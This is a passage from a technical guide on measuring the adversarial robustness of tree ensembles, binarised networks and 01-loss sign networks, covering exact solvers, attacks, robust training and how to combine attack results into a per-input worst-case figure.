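0.03p₁ + 0.02p₂ ≤ b

0.03p₃ ≤ b

The first line rules out an input that lies below 0.50 but not below 0.53. The second requires a wrong answer, and the last two measure how far each feature has moved. The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = p₃ = 1 and b = 0.03. Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, with constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree and keep that leaf consistent with the thresholds on its path. Constraints of the same kind can express rules about valid inputs, for instance that exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be on.

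Dropping the whole-number requirement makes the program much simpler in theory. In the example, the relaxed program gives p₁ = p₂ = 0.42, p₃ = 0.69 and b = 0.021. These fractional values match no real input, because an input is either below a threshold or not, but 0.021 is still a valid lower bound on the true 0.03. On real ensembles the bound is poor. For boosted trees on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues got an average of 0.003 from the relaxed program, compared with 0.011 from the exact one, and the relaxed program took nearly as long to solve.

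Another approach uses SMT solvers, which are programs that work with logical formulas that may contain arithmetic. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes VeriGB, a tool built on such a solver. VeriGB encodes each leaf as the conditions on its path, each tree as a choice among its leaves, and the ensemble as the sum of the chosen values. The solver then searches for an input within the budget that gets a different class. If it finds one, that input is an adversarial example; if it proves that none exists, the original input is certified. Before the search, VeriGB removes all leaves that no input within the budget can reach, and it tests each wrong class in a separate process.

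Solvers calculate with a small numerical tolerance, and a minimum distortion puts the altered input right on a threshold, so a solution can fall on the wrong side. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore moved the altered input a further 0.0001 past the threshold. The evaluator should run every solution through the real model, and treat the original input as undecided if the model still classifies the altered one correctly.

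### Fast bounds from both sides

If the exact program takes too long, two faster methods can bound the answer from below and above. Chen and colleagues find a lower bound on the minimum distortion by solving the clique problem in stages. At first they ignore all conflicts and assume the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at once. They then merge the trees into groups of two to four, list the combinations that are possible within each group, and add up the groups' worst cases. Repeated merging tightens the bound until a single group is left and the answer is exact. The evaluator can stop after any stage and still have a valid certificate.

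*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that finds an upper bound by moving from leaf to leaf.

1. Start from a misclassified input, and note which leaf it reaches in each tree.
2. List the combinations of leaves that differ from the current one in a single tree and whose boxes still overlap.
3. Of those that give a wrong answer, move to the one closest to the original input.
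4. Repeat until no neighbouring combination is closer, and keep the best result from 20 random starts.

Only trees with a threshold that touches the current point can bring it closer, so the second step takes about as much computation as evaluating the model once. Changing a leaf may also move several features at once, which lets the attack continue from points where every single-feature move fails.

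Zhang and colleagues attacked the boosted ensembles that Chen and colleagues had verified. The table gives average L∞ distortions on a scale from 0 to 1. Sign-OPT is the label-only attack that searches over directions. The averages cover different numbers of test inputs, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Data and training | Lower bound from cliques | Exact minimum | Leaf attack | Sign-OPT | Time for the exact answer, per input |
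|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 6 minutes |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.513 | 20 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ordinary | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.155 | 15 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), robust | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.254 | 74 minutes |
| Forest cover types, ordinary | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 10 minutes |
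| Forest cover types, robust | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.064 | 14 minutes |
| Particle collisions, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 52 minutes |
| Particle collisions, robust | 0.0063 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 73 minutes |

The leaf attack took less than half a second per input on all of these models, and computing the lower bound took at most 18 seconds. For the robust digit model, the two bounds are within 15% of each other, which would be precise enough for most purposes. For the ordinary digit model, they differ by a factor of 2.6, though the true value is tiny wherever it falls between them.

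Sign-OPT's estimate of the minimum distortion was 14 times the true value for the ordinary digit model, but only about twice the true value for the robust model. An evaluator relying on Sign-OPT alone would conclude that robust training had raised the minimum distortion by a factor of 2.6, when the true factor was about 19. A weak attack can therefore bias a comparison in an unexpected direction. Here, it hid much of the benefit of an effective defence because it overstated the ordinary model's robustness more than the robust model's.

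### How fragile ordinary tree ensembles are

An exact minimum of 0.014 for digits is less than four steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Einziger and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by only one step. Their solver still found adversarial examples for 25% to 84% of the digit images, depending on the number and depth of the trees, although the models were 88% to 97% accurate.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared tree ensembles with other models at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest made errors on at most 0.25% of test images, among the best results, but they were the least robust under all four norms tested. The comparison with the neural network is not quite fair, because the figures for the trees are exact minima, while those for the network and for a support vector machine come from attacks, which may have missed smaller changes. But the solver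 also found exact minima for two linear classifiers and for a model built from many linear pieces, and these too were more robust than the trees.

As in the random forest for 8s and 9s, the weakness comes from thresholds just above black. Andriushchenko and Hein found many of these, and others just below white, in an ordinary boosted model for 2s and 6s. More than 80% of the pixels in those images are completely black or white. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such thresholds, because they separate the unaltered training images just as well as a threshold midway between black and white.

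### Training trees to withstand attack

To make their boosted model more robust, Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data in every boosting round, more than 11 million in total. Each example changed at most 28 of the 784 pixels. Against changes to a few pixels, the new model appeared more robust than any other in the comparison. However, the exact solver had not finished after a day, so they reported the best attack found within an hour, and smaller successful changes may exist. Under the other three norms, the training certainly made the model less robust, because the one-hour search found smaller distortions than the exact minima for the original model.

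Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest an explanation. Boosting never revises its early trees, so later examples cannot repair them. Their own method builds robustness into every split. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold with the best score on the data as it is. Robust training picks the pair whose score is best after an attacker has moved the data to spoil it:

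best split = the (feature, threshold) that maximises the lowest score over all changes within ε

In an illustration with ten points, a horizontal split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie within ε of the line, so an attacker can cause every point to be misclassified. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but all seven stay correct under attack, so robust training selects it.

Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides, but finding the worst combination of such moves is too slow to do at every split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check just four cases: no points move, all the points near the threshold move left, all of them move right, or they swap sides. On the task of telling 2s from 6s, this approximation raised the exact minimum distortion from 0.064 to 0.315 and lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The gains were smaller on other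 data. On one genetic dataset, the distortion rose from 0.034 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

Andriushchenko and Hein instead train against a certificate, a guaranteed bound on the worst case. They compute it by taking the worst leaf each tree can reach within the perturbation budget and adding up the leaf values. A single perturbation may not reach all of these leaves, so the true worst case can be better than this sum but never worse. They choose each new tree to improve this bound. The table gives exact robust accuracy, which they computed by mixed-integer programming for boosted trees of depth four.

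| Data | Budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Adversarial examples added | Method of Chen and colleagues | Method of Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Genetic data (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 9.3% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
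| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Road signs, 30 and 70 km/h | 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Road signs, 100 km/h and roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

No attack can lower these figures at the stated budgets. The table also shows that flatness and robustness are different properties. The models in all four columns are equally flat, with no usable gradient, yet their robust accuracy on the shoe images ranges from 0.2% to 92.0%. The difference comes from where training put the thresholds. In the robust model for 2s and 6s, nearly all the thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 cannot reach them.

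This also suggests why digits gained so much more than forest types or particle collisions. Digit images have a wide gap between dark and bright pixel values, and a threshold can sit in the middle of it. Continuous measurements often have no such gap, so some examples will lie close to any threshold.

Robust trees are of limited use for photographs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees have an exact robust accuracy of 25.3%, compared with a certified 32.0% for the best convolutional network in their comparison. Even without an attack, the trees classify only 41.5% of the images correctly. They do much better on all ten MNIST digits, with 97.3% accuracy and 87.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

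Their training also makes the simple tree-by-tree certificate more accurate. For ordinary trees, this certificate can be far too pessimistic; it certified none of the 2s and 6s, although 10.4% were robust. For the robustly trained trees, it certified 95.9%, just below the exact 96.2%, and was orders of magnitude faster than the solver.

Calzavara and colleagues restricted the ensemble so that exact verification is always fast. Thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the budget apart. A feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict. To attack a majority vote, the attacker combines the smallest perturbations that succeed against more than half of the trees. For N nodes and m trees, verification takes time proportional to N + m log m. The stumps above would qualify only for budgets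 below 0.015, because two of them split x₁ at 0.50 and 0.53.

Calzavara and colleagues' algorithm trains an ordinary forest and then prunes it until the condition holds. They report that the pruned forest takes seconds to verify and is more robust than a traditional forest, but somewhat less accurate. The certificate is exact only up to the budget the designer chose before training.

### Robust detectors without robust training

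The last row of the table is an exception. Ordinary boosted trees that tell 100 km/h signs from roadworks signs kept 94.0% accuracy at 8/255, and two of the three robust methods did slightly worse.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, studies a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost ensemble of 300, both trained in the ordinary way to detect attacks in network traffic. The attacker may alter the 42 of 82 features that depend at least partly on what the attacker's own computer sends. A budget of 0.2 on the study's logarithmic scale lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five.

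Zaro first tried a random search and then one that uses the trees' thresholds, and both almost always failed to find an evasion. The searches might have failed because they were too weak, so Zaro also solved the exact program for up to 200 traffic records per type of attack in each of five runs. At a budget of 0.2, the forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the records whatever the attacker did, and the figure for XGBoost rounds to 100%. At 0.5, the figures were at least 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Across all runs, the solver found 55 working evasions and left 49 records undecided.

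This robustness is real within the stated limits and didn't come from robust training, but it may come from the limits themselves. Zaro suggests, without having tested it, that many splits use features the attacker may not change, such as the size of the victim's replies. The alarm threshold may also help, because the detectors flag any traffic that scores higher than 99% of harmless traffic. An attacker therefore has to lower the score to the level of ordinary traffic, not just past the halfway point. Repeating the exact search with the attacker allowed to change all 82 features would show how much of the robustness comes from the trees. When Square Attack could change every feature, it broke XGBoost detectors on other traffic data quite easily.

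The certificates also don't cover new types of attack. The forest and XGBoost are both almost perfectly robust to small changes in the attacks they were trained on, but when Zaro left one type of attack out of the training data, the forest detected on average 76.2% of it and XGBoost only 40.2%.

### Binarised networks

A binarised network can also be translated into logic. If a neuron's weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, its weighted sum depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights. With five inputs and a threshold of zero, it outputs +1 exactly when at least three agree. The whole network becomes a set of these counting rules. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, can then search for an input within the budget that the network classifies differently. Einziger and colleagues mention earlier work that verified binarised digit networks this way.

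An ordinary SAT solver has to expand each counting rule into many small clauses, which makes these rules awkward to handle. Jia and Rinard, in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), built a solver that handles them directly. They also trained their networks to be easy to verify, with few connections per neuron and low counts. They obtained exact results for small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 hundreds to thousands of times faster than for real-valued networks of the same design, so binarisation makes a network easier to verify exactly even though it makes gradient attacks harder.

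### Where solvers stop scaling

For tree ensembles, the limit depends on the number of trees, their depth and the number of features. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees (2025)* found that a solver's run time on random forests grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both depth and number of trees. Robust models also tend to take longer than ordinary ones of similar size, as the run times above show. The solver has to find the nearest adversarial example and rule out every smaller change, and for a robust input that means ruling out many more combinations of leaves.

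An evaluator can save time by asking only whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, instead of looking for the smallest one. The fast methods help here too, because an input needs the solver only if the leaf attack fails to break it and the clique bound fails to certify it. If the model can still be changed, shallower trees are worth trying. Einziger and colleagues compared boosted digit models of nearly equal accuracy, and certified 53% of the images for a model with 100 trees of depth 4, but 27.5% for one with 18 trees of depth 20. Almost none of their runs on these models timed out, so the gap reflects a difference in robustness, not unfinished runs.

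Time-outs need careful treatment because the inputs that cause them are not a random sample. With 100 trees of depth ten and a ten-minute limit, Einziger and colleagues certified 15% of the digit images at a budget of one brightness step, found adversarial examples for 25%, and got no answer for 60%. The share of robust images could therefore be anything from 15% to 75%. Leaving out the undecided images would give 37.5%, which these results don't support.

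## Case study: sign networks trained without gradients

An exact solver can handle one small sign network, but a majority vote of many such networks is usually too large for it, so claims about the vote's robustness rest on attacks. Between 2020 and 2024, Yunzhe Xue, Usman Roshan and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology published a series of such claims. They trained sign networks on the 01 loss by coordinate search and reported that, without adversarial training, these networks withstand attacks that defeat ordinary networks of the same size. Some of this robustness may be real, but their own measurements show that some of the attacks were too weak.

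### Why the 01 loss might help

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) first proposed the idea as a conjecture in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*. The coordinate search described earlier lowers the 01 loss, which is the number of errors. The final classifier combines the votes of networks trained from different random starts.

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, explain why they expected adversarial examples to transfer poorly to 01 loss models. Most losses grow with the size of the error, so one odd training image far on the wrong side can tilt the whole boundary. Under the 01 loss, that image counts as one error wherever it lies, so the boundary may end up somewhere else, and adversarial examples built on an ordinary model may not cross it. The sign function also helps, because a hidden value changes only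 when the input crosses that node's boundary, whereas in a sigmoid network the hidden values shift as the input moves, and several small shifts can add up to a wrong answer. Finally, many different networks make equally few errors, so an adversarial example built on the network from one training run may not fool the network from another.

These are mostly reasons to expect poor transfer, and they don't show that the boundary lies farther from the images. If anything, the 01 loss does less to push the boundary away, because it counts an image just inside the correct region as fully correct, whereas cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger margin. Xue's dissertation also argues that an unsmooth function makes the attacker's search harder, "so the robustness can be improved", but a harder search doesn't change the minimum distortion.

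Xue and colleagues ran the strongest possible L∞ attack, which shifts every pixel against the sign of its weight, on a linear 01 loss classifier for CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars. At a budget of 0.0625 (16 brightness steps), accuracy fell from 81.1% to 0.8%. When they transferred adversarial examples from a support vector machine, accuracy fell only to 41.3%. The 01 loss alone had given the classifier almost no robustness, and the transfer attack overstated its robust accuracy by more than 40 points.

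### The evidence of 2020

The group's early results for networks come mainly from transfer attacks. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Defending against substitute model black box adversarial attacks with the 01 loss*, compared two kinds of network, combining 32 networks of each kind by vote, with 20 hidden nodes per network. They attacked both kinds with FGSM examples from a larger sigmoid network trained on the target's labels. The table gives the remaining accuracy on two classes from each data set.

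| Data | Budget (L∞) | 01 loss sign networks | Sigmoid networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0625 | 58% | 19.3% |
| STL10 photographs | 0.0625 | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.0625 | 57% | 27.6% |
| Street signs | 0.03125 | 34.6% | 24% |
| Faces, brown or black hair | 0.0625 | 37.1% | 1.9% |

The comparison favours the sign networks because the substitute belongs to the same family as the sigmoid targets. Xue and colleagues write that nothing indicates that the sign networks are robust to attacks that search for the decision boundary directly.

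Xue and colleagues used a heuristic white-box attack on a single sign network. It took one hidden node at a time, shifted every pixel to push that node towards the other sign, and stopped if the final answer changed. It could not search for a change that flips several nodes together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.9% under this attack and 63.7% on examples transferred from a sigmoid network. On handwritten digits, the figures were 69.5% and 42.3%. When a black-box attack outperforms a white-box attack, as the transferred examples did here, it is a warning sign of gradient masking. Xue and colleagues concede that their white-box attack may not be the most powerful.

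In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, also from 2020, Xue and colleagues estimated the minimum distortion for a 01 loss network, a sigmoid network and a binarised network on two CIFAR-10 classes. The estimate was clearly largest for the 01 loss network, with or without noise added in training. Under a transfer attack with a budget of 0.125, the 01 loss network kept 40% accuracy, while the other two kept almost none. The binarised network also has sign activations, so sign activations alone don't explain the 40%. However, the distortions are only estimates and come from a single pair of classes.

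### PGD on 45 pairs of classes

*Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later made a larger comparison, covering all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. It tested four models, each of which combines the votes of eight networks with 20 hidden nodes. Two of the models use ReLU, the usual activation, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Under PGD, the accuracy of three models fell to nearly 0%, while the 01 loss model kept 31%.

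Xue's dissertation has results for each pair, and the table gives the averages. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 16/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps. The last column gives the median L2 distance that HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, needed on 100 images per pair, averaged over the pairs.

| Loss | Activation | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Backpropagation | 87.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
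| Cross-entropy | Sign | Backpropagation with a substitute derivative | 85.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Coordinate search | 86.8% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 01 loss | Sign | Coordinate search | 83.2% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 1.05 |

In the third row, coordinate search seemed to make a ReLU network more robust under FGSM, but the advantage disappeared under PGD, a stronger attack. The 31.4% in the last row might also shrink under a better attack.

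The dissertation doesn't name the surrogate derivative that PGD used for the sign functions, or explain how the attack combined the eight networks. It says only that an approximate method can supply the derivative where a function has none. When PGD attacked the eight 01 loss networks individually on birds and deer, it reduced each one to between 0% and 0.4% accuracy. A zero gradient could not have done that, so the surrogate worked well on individual networks.

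The same examples barely lowered the accuracy of the other seven networks, which stayed between 53% and 71%. The corresponding figures for the eight ReLU networks were at most 6%. The 01 loss model therefore seems robust only when its networks vote, so an evaluator most needs to know how the attack handled the vote.

The results behind the 31.4% also varied widely, from 8.5% on birds and deer to 72.8% on frogs and ships. On STL10, whose images have nine times as many values as CIFAR-10's, the 01 loss model averaged 8.5% and the ReLU model 7.7%, so the advantage nearly vanished. Convolutional versions on CIFAR-10 kept 9.0% with the 01 loss and 3.7% with ReLU and backpropagation.

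### Where HopSkipJump overstated the distance

The convolutional networks also allow a check on HopSkipJump. Against those with sign activations and ordinary backpropagation, its median distance averaged 5.2, four times the 1.3 for the ReLU networks. An evaluator with only these figures would call the sign networks much more robust. But PGD left the same sign networks at 4.3% accuracy, using changes of at most 16/255 in each of an image's 3,072 values. The L2 length of such a change is at most

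16/255 × √3072 = 3.48

Most images therefore had an adversarial example within a distance of 3.48, yet HopSkipJump's median distance was larger than that for 43 of the 45 pairs. For aeroplanes and horses its median was 7.6, at least twice the true value, since PGD had found adversarial examples for almost 90% of the correctly classified images. The convolutional 01 loss networks show the same contradiction. HopSkipJump's median averaged 4.8 on them, but their accuracy under PGD was only 9.0%.

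The attack had stopped after at most 40 rounds per image, and Xue notes that longer runs might bring the distances closer together.

For the smaller networks in the table, HopSkipJump finds only a modest difference, with an average of 1.05 for the 01 loss model and 0.90 for the ReLU model. The Boundary Attack reverses the order, with an average of 2.42 for the 01 loss model and 2.70 for the ReLU model. The results for cats and ships are particularly odd, because HopSkipJump needed slightly smaller changes against the 01 loss model (1.34) than against the ReLU model (1.45), but PGD left the 01 loss model with 48.6% accuracy and the ReLU model with 1.1%.

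PGD may have been too weak there, or the 01 loss model may really be more robust in L∞ than in L2. The training method makes the second explanation plausible. Each hidden node's weight vector has length 1, so a typical weight is about 0.018, while one search step changes a single weight by 0.17. In 1,000 rounds a hidden node gets about 50 such steps, and may come to depend heavily on a few dozen input values. An L2 attacker can concentrate on those values, but an L∞ attacker can change each by at most the fixed budget. Running HopSkipJump with the L∞ norm on the same images would help distinguish the two explanations.

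### The loss, the sign function or the vote

The 2023 paper concludes that the 01 loss provides the defence, since a ReLU model trained by coordinate search was also vulnerable to PGD. But that model differs from the 01 loss model in both activation and loss, and the sign model trained by backpropagation differs from it in both loss and training method. Isolating the effect of the loss would require a sign network trained by coordinate search on cross-entropy.

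Yang, Yang and colleagues tested this combination in *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, using ensembles of 100 networks that vote. On five chest X-rays and five images of colorectal tissue, HopSkipJump's adversarial images were at an average L2 distance of 22.3 from the originals for networks trained on cross-entropy and 17.7 for those trained on the 01 loss. On two sets of heart recordings, each loss did better on one. These results give no reason to think the 01 loss improves robustness, but they are compatible with a benefit from sign activations and coordinate search together.

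They are also weak evidence about true distances. On one tissue image, HopSkipJump needed a distance of 39.8, or about 60 brightness steps per colour value, to fool an undefended ResNet-18. Unless the two tissues are exceptionally easy to tell apart, the attack had probably stalled. On the X-rays, an ordinary sigmoid network had a larger average distance (13.6) than the 01 loss networks (12.3).

Voting could produce some real robustness. Take five classifiers like the one for the grey picture, each with a score of 2 but with unrelated weights of +1 and −1. An attacker can fool any one of them by changing every pixel by 0.02. The other four don't change their answers, because the harmful and harmless changes roughly cancel. To fool all five, the attacker can move each pixel against the majority of its five weights. Each classifier then agrees with the majority on about 69% of the pixels, so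 its score falls by

(0.69 − 0.31) × 100ε ≈ 38ε

and the attack needs a budget of about 0.053. That is 2.7 times the budget for a single classifier. Fooling 51 unrelated classifiers at once, enough to win a vote of 100, would take about nine times the budget for one.

Real networks trained on the same images share some weight directions, so the gain should be smaller. Still, this mechanism fits the results on birds and deer, where single networks failed completely and their adversarial examples didn't transfer. It also explains why the vote can be vulnerable even when adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks. In the example, attacking one network at a time fails against all five classifiers, while a joint attack succeeds at 0.053. On birds and deer, PGD on the whole vote left only 8.5% accuracy, so joint adversarial examples were common there too.

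### TextFooler and the eight votes

*Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (Xue and Roshan, 2024) tested the networks on text. TextFooler is a program that finds the words that most influence a classifier's score and replaces them with similar words until the label changes. Each model was again a vote of eight networks or a forest of eight trees. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

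| Model | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 loss sign network | 82% → 51% | 85% → 54% | 74% → 14% | 99% → 93% |
| Sigmoid network | 85% → 0% | 87.3% → 0.2% | 75% → 2.3% | 99% → 51.4% |
| Binarised network | 83.8% → 21.5% | 85% → 32.3% | 73.2% → 5.8% | 99.1% → 75.6% |
| Random forest | 76.7% → 11% | 77.7% → 7.5% | 68.1% → 2.1% | 96.7% → 72.2% |
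| 01 loss convolutional network, average pooling | 84.9% → 0.2% | 89.4% → 19.5% | 77.6% → 13.1% | 85.7% → 5.7% |
| 01 loss convolutional network, counting | 80.7% → 67.9% | 89.6% → 64.6% | 76.6% → 40.9% | 84.3% → 66.7% |

Xue and Roshan's explanation amounts to masking. TextFooler needs probabilities, which they calculated by counting the votes of the eight networks, so only nine values are possible. They say these probabilities are not useful enough for an effective attack. If all eight networks agree and no single word changes a vote, every word looks equally unimportant, and TextFooler has no basis for choosing among them.

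The convolutional network with average pooling complicates this explanation because it was also a vote of eight, yet TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB from 84.9% to 0.2% with about 300 queries per review. So a coarse score doesn't always stop the attack, nor does combining the 01 loss with sign activations always protect the model.

The last two rows differ only in how the network combines evidence from across the text. Average pooling divides by the length, so four telling words make up 40% of a ten-word text but only 4% of a hundred-word one. The other version counts the positive outputs without dividing. The accuracies fit two explanations. Counting may keep the network correct after several words have changed, which would be real robustness. It may also make the outputs so one-sided that the score stops changing, which would only hinder TextFooler.

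A better attack would guide its search with the average of the weighted sums inside the eight networks, and use the real vote only to check for success. The short comments average 20 words, so the evaluator could try every change of one or two words. With 50 possible replacements per word, a 20-word comment has 1,000 one-word changes and 475,000 two-word changes. Trying them all would give the exact robust accuracy against attackers limited to two of those replacements.

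### The tests that would decide

Xue and Roshan have posted a public challenge to break their CIFAR-10 models, and in February 2024 they wrote that it remained undefeated. This is weak evidence of robustness unless strong attackers have tried, and the work has drawn little attention. The university's page for the 2020 distortion paper by Xue and colleagues lists five citations. All the results above come from the same research group, but its models, data and code are public, so others can run stronger tests.

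On the evidence so far, the vote probably adds some real distance, but the 31% is likely to fall, perhaps by a lot, once an attack targets all eight networks together. The following tests would show how much of the 31% is real.

1. Solve single networks exactly. With 20 hidden nodes there are about a million patterns of signs, and many drop out because some nodes cannot flip within the budget. The exact L∞ distances for 100 images would show how far each attack overstates them. An attack that misses by a factor of two on one network should not decide a claim about eight.
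2. Run BPDA on the whole vote with several surrogates, from the plain straight-through estimator to curves fitted to each node's distance from its threshold. To replace the vote itself, the loss can use the average of the eight final weighted sums, or only the five networks closest to failing. The attack needs hundreds of steps and several restarts.
3. Run decision-based attacks until they converge, on all 2,000 test images of each pair. HopSkipJump should use the L∞ norm and start from several images of the other class, as well as from BPDA's successes at larger budgets.
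4. Increase the number of votes from one to two, four and eight. If voting creates real distance, the exact minimum should grow for as long as the solver can keep up, and the best attacks should show the same growth. Eight networks have 160 hidden nodes, too many to enumerate, but a mixed-integer solver may still settle images for which few nodes can flip.
5. Train the missing combinations. Sign networks trained by coordinate search on cross-entropy, with the same number of votes, would isolate the effect of the loss. Backpropagation networks trained to disagree in their weak directions would show whether a diverse vote is enough without coordinate search.

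If BPDA or a converged HopSkipJump lowers the 01 loss model's accuracy to nearly 0% at 16/255, the 31% was due to a poor attack signal. If both attacks stall near 31% after coming close to the exact answers on single networks, larger true distances to adversarial examples become the better explanation, and the solver could prove this for individual images by certifying them. Frogs and ships are the best pair to start with because PGD left accuracy at 72.8% there, which gives a better attack the most room to lower it.

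## Last step: reach a verdict and word the claim

By now, PGD with a substitute derivative, transferred examples and a label-only attack have each left a different share of the inputs unbroken. Most readers will see only the one-sentence conclusion that the evaluator draws from these results. The fullest advice on reaching it comes from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues and the 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. Both are mainly about models with usable gradients, so some of their advice has to change for non-differentiable models.

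### The 2019 guidelines without a gradient

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who takes as long as the best attack requires. Their checklist lists errors that spoiled earlier evaluations. They warn against following it mechanically, because a worthless defence could probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not.

| Advice | What changes when the model is flat |
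|---|---|
| Start from a strong optimisation attack such as PGD | PGD needs a substitute derivative, and without one its result is worth nothing |
| Try at least one gradient-free attack and one that sees only the label | These become main attacks instead of cross-checks |
| Check that gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones on nearly every input | The best white-box attack, such as BPDA or a leaf-by-leaf search, takes the place of plain PGD in this comparison |
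| Double the number of iterations and see whether more inputs break | The same test applies to queries, and an attack may need over 100,000 of them |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The evaluator replaces the flat operations with smooth ones and attacks the result |
| Look for a provable approach | Tree ensembles and small sign networks often allow one |

Convergence matters most, because query attacks improve slowly. Suppose each doubling of the queries breaks another 1% of the inputs. The attack would seem to have converged after one doubling, but ten doublings, or about a thousand times the queries, would break another 10%. The evaluator should try several doublings on a small sample before concluding that the attack has converged.

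Carlini and colleagues also advise against running many nearly identical attacks. A long table of such attacks may amount to only one test. Plain PGD, PGD with momentum and PGD with an automatic step size will all fail if they share a bad surrogate. ZOO and NES will both fail on a forest if their steps are too short to cross a threshold.

### Designing an attack for the model

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the original papers already included adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen defences turned out much weaker than reported. The tools for breaking them were already well known, but the earlier evaluations lacked a method for choosing among those tools.

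1. Read the paper and the code, and write down why the original attacks might have missed adversarial examples.
2. Choose a loss whose higher values really do mean a stronger attack.
3. Choose a way of raising that loss, which need not use gradients.
4. Run the attack, find out where it fails, and revise the explanation.

One defence combined binary classifiers by majority vote, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. That is impossible because an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same grey picture, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues removed some operations that made the gradient fragile and targeted several wrong classes in turn. Their attack cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to 5%.

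Tramèr and colleagues also advise keeping attacks simple. Another defence rejected an input if random noise changed its class too easily, or if its nearest adversarial example was too far away. Its designers had attacked it with a weighted sum of four losses, using BPDA for the two that were non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier was very confident about, then used binary search along the line between it and the original to find an input that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy to below 1%.

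They conclude from this case that BPDA should be a last resort. That advice is too strict for a sign network, because every layer has flat operations and no simpler loss avoids them. It does fit models in which only the last step is flat, such as a vote, because the evaluator can attack the numbers used to compute the vote.

They add an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Passing even a long fixed list of attacks therefore proves little.

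### Combining the attacks input by input

An input counts as unbroken only if every attack failed on it. Write c(x, a) = 1 if the model still classifies x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

average over inputs x of ( minimum over attacks a of c(x, a) )

Accuracy under the single strongest attack is always equal to or higher than per-example worst-case accuracy, because it averages over examples before taking the minimum over attacks.

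Suppose a sign network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The evaluator attacks those 900 with PGD using the straight-through estimator, with adversarial examples transferred from substitute models, and with a decision-based attack, all at the same L∞ budget.

| Attacks that broke the image | Images |
|---|---|
| PGD only | 40 |
| Transfer only | 60 |
| Decision-based only | 170 |
| PGD and transfer | 30 |
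| PGD and decision-based | 90 |
| Transfer and decision-based | 140 |
| All three | 160 |
| None | 210 |

Of 1,000 images, the model classifies 580 correctly under PGD, 510 under the transfer attack and 340 under the decision-based attack. It classifies only 210 correctly under all three, so robust accuracy is at most 21.0%. Reporting only the strongest attack would have given 34.0%, and averaging the three would have given 47.7%, which does not correspond to any attacker.

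A fourth attack of a different kind would probably break more images and lower the 21.0% further. Of the 690 broken images, 270 were broken by only one attack. If the attacks had come close to finding every image that can be broken, they would mostly have broken the same ones.

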